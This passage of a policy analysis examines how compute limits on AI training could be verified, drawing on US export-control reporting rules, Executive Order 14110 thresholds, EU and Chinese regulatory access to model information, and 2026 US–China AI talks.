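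BIS had earlier tried to restrict training by its purpose. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a May 2025 policy statement on companies that supply chips to data centres for training AI models for firms headquartered in China. BIS considered such supply a warning sign of possible military-intelligence use or weapons development. The later rule may have a capacity threshold partly because the number of chips a customer rents is much easier to check than the purpose of its model.

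The rule can affect chips that were exported legally and are already in place. A foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts using them to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. Operators that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence. Compliance therefore depends on continuing to know who uses the chips, as it would under a treaty that limited training runs.

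### What buyers disclosed in return for chips

Some countries and companies have accepted American monitoring in exchange for chips. In 2024 BIS created a programme that would let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers, security and compliance procedures. The host country's government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe.

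That programme ended with the rule of November 2026, but the United States had separately agreed deals in May 2025 with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for large exports of advanced chips. According to Mondaq (2026), the deals included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips on similar conditions.

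The Emirates still don't have unrestricted access to advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule requires a licence for exports there unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Companies with American headquarters can receive chips in those countries without a licence, subject to monthly reports. MIRI's draft treaty would require states to renew their chip registers only every 90 days, but those registers would cover far more chips.

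Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use to the government, according to The Vanguard USA. Both figures would be useful in a chip count. Malaysia would lose little secrecy if it kept them to itself, but more if the United States demanded them in return for export licences.

These cases suggest that commercial data centres can operate under fairly detailed checks on hardware and customers. But the buyers had a strong incentive to agree, since they wanted American chips and had few good alternatives. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also partners of the United States, not rivals that expect it to exploit their weaknesses in a war. China has more to fear from disclosure, and the United States can offer it less in return as China's own chips improve.

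### American reports on large training runs

The United States briefly required its companies to report both large training runs and large groups of chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to:

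- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations;
- groups of computers in one data centre that had fast connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

A group of about 100,000 H100s would reach the last threshold when computing with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The thresholds were therefore aimed at the very largest projects of the time. The limit for an ordinary model was 100 times the one in MIRI's draft treaty. A company could have had 10,000 chips at each of several sites without reporting them, as long as it did no run above the threshold.

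Owners of a reportable cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power, which are among the main secrets a chip count exposes. Developers of reportable models had to describe their training activities, report the results of safety tests, and disclose who possessed the weights and how these were protected, but they did not have to submit the weights. The government received declarations but had no system of network taps or re-execution to check what the chips had computed.

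In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including those in progress and those planned within the next six months. Companies would also have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS. Advance notice would give the government time to respond, but a rival that obtained the reports could use them to follow a company's plans.

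BIS never finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration described earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation, so the revocation is weak evidence about secrecy. But it shows that a change of president can end even domestic reporting, so a treaty that depended on such reports would need a firmer legal basis.

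The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 relies more on the companies. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but they cannot be sued for breaking it. An auditor that a company can choose or dismiss is also very different from an inspector who reports to Beijing. The companies have at least accepted in principle that outsiders should examine some of their work.

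### What regulators in Europe and China can see

Regulators in the European Union have broader access to information about models. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and provide it on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the data used, and the computation that training required.

An official who knew the FLOP and the number of parameters could use the earlier formula to estimate how many tokens the company had trained on. The European Union therefore requires companies to disclose several facts that a well-designed run inspection would be meant to conceal. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and companies that break the rules can be fined.

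The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documentation is not enough or if it needs to investigate serious risks across the Union. It can ask for access through an online interface or other technical means, including access to source code. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. Foreign companies may accept such access to sell in a market of about 450 million people, even though their governments would refuse it under an arms treaty.

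The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of what kind of organisation uses them. European governments agreed to let a shared regulator examine commercial models but exempted their own sensitive AI work. Such an exclusion does little harm in a product safety law, but a similar one in a treaty could leave room for prohibited training runs.

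China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, also give regulators access to information about training. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithms work. It must give the authorities any technical and data support they need. Officials must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential.

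The Chinese measures apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover systems developed or used internally, including military ones. They also set no FLOP threshold. Chinese officials can use their access to control what chatbots say as well as to reduce other risks, so some of their reasons for reading training data would not apply to a treaty inspector.

Both systems are evidence that companies can operate while a regulator has rights to some of their most valuable technical information, but not that a government would let a rival have it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, when a Chinese company explains its training data to a Chinese official, the disclosure barely changes what the United States could gain in a conflict, unless the United States steals the records. Domestic reports could still support an agreement if each government checked its own companies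 and gave the other only a statement of compliance, but each would then have to trust the other's regulator.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue's purpose is to exchange "views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announced commitments do not include a count of chips, a limit on training runs or visits by inspectors.

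Trump also said that he did not want to open American AI to China. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he explained that the United States was leading by at least a year, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". This is close to the secrecy problem in arms control theory, because the state with the better technology expects to lose more from openness. But Trump was speaking generally about integration with China, not responding to a proposal for protected inspections, so we can't infer from his remark whether he would reject a chip count that revealed no model designs.

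Before the next summit, Bessent described the dialogue more fully in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), saying the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Each could explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without showing the other its models. The incident channel would let each government decide what to report. Both measures would reveal few secrets, but neither would let a government confirm what the other has told it.

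Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which says Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

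Two governments can agree to a principle of this kind without revealing any secrets, but neither can check whether the other is following it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi similarly affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing on such principles may make later talks easier, but it is a step towards accepting inspections only if the governments also discuss how to verify their promises.

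Trump has shown some interest in shared rules. After the Shenzhen summit, he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but added that he would not support regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". An international inspectorate is therefore hard to imagine under his presidency, although he might object less to an arrangement between the two governments.

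David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has gone further and said that commitments on AI cannot be verified. Anyone who believes this has no reason to give up even a little secrecy, because inspections would give nothing useful in return. The United States used a similar argument against the biological weapons protocol in 2001. Yet the Trump administration now expects chip suppliers to find out whether a data centre in Malaysia is renting more than about 750 chips to a Chinese company. It can cut off suppliers and data centres that fail to cooperate, but this threat would have much less effect on a Chinese government able to make its own chips.
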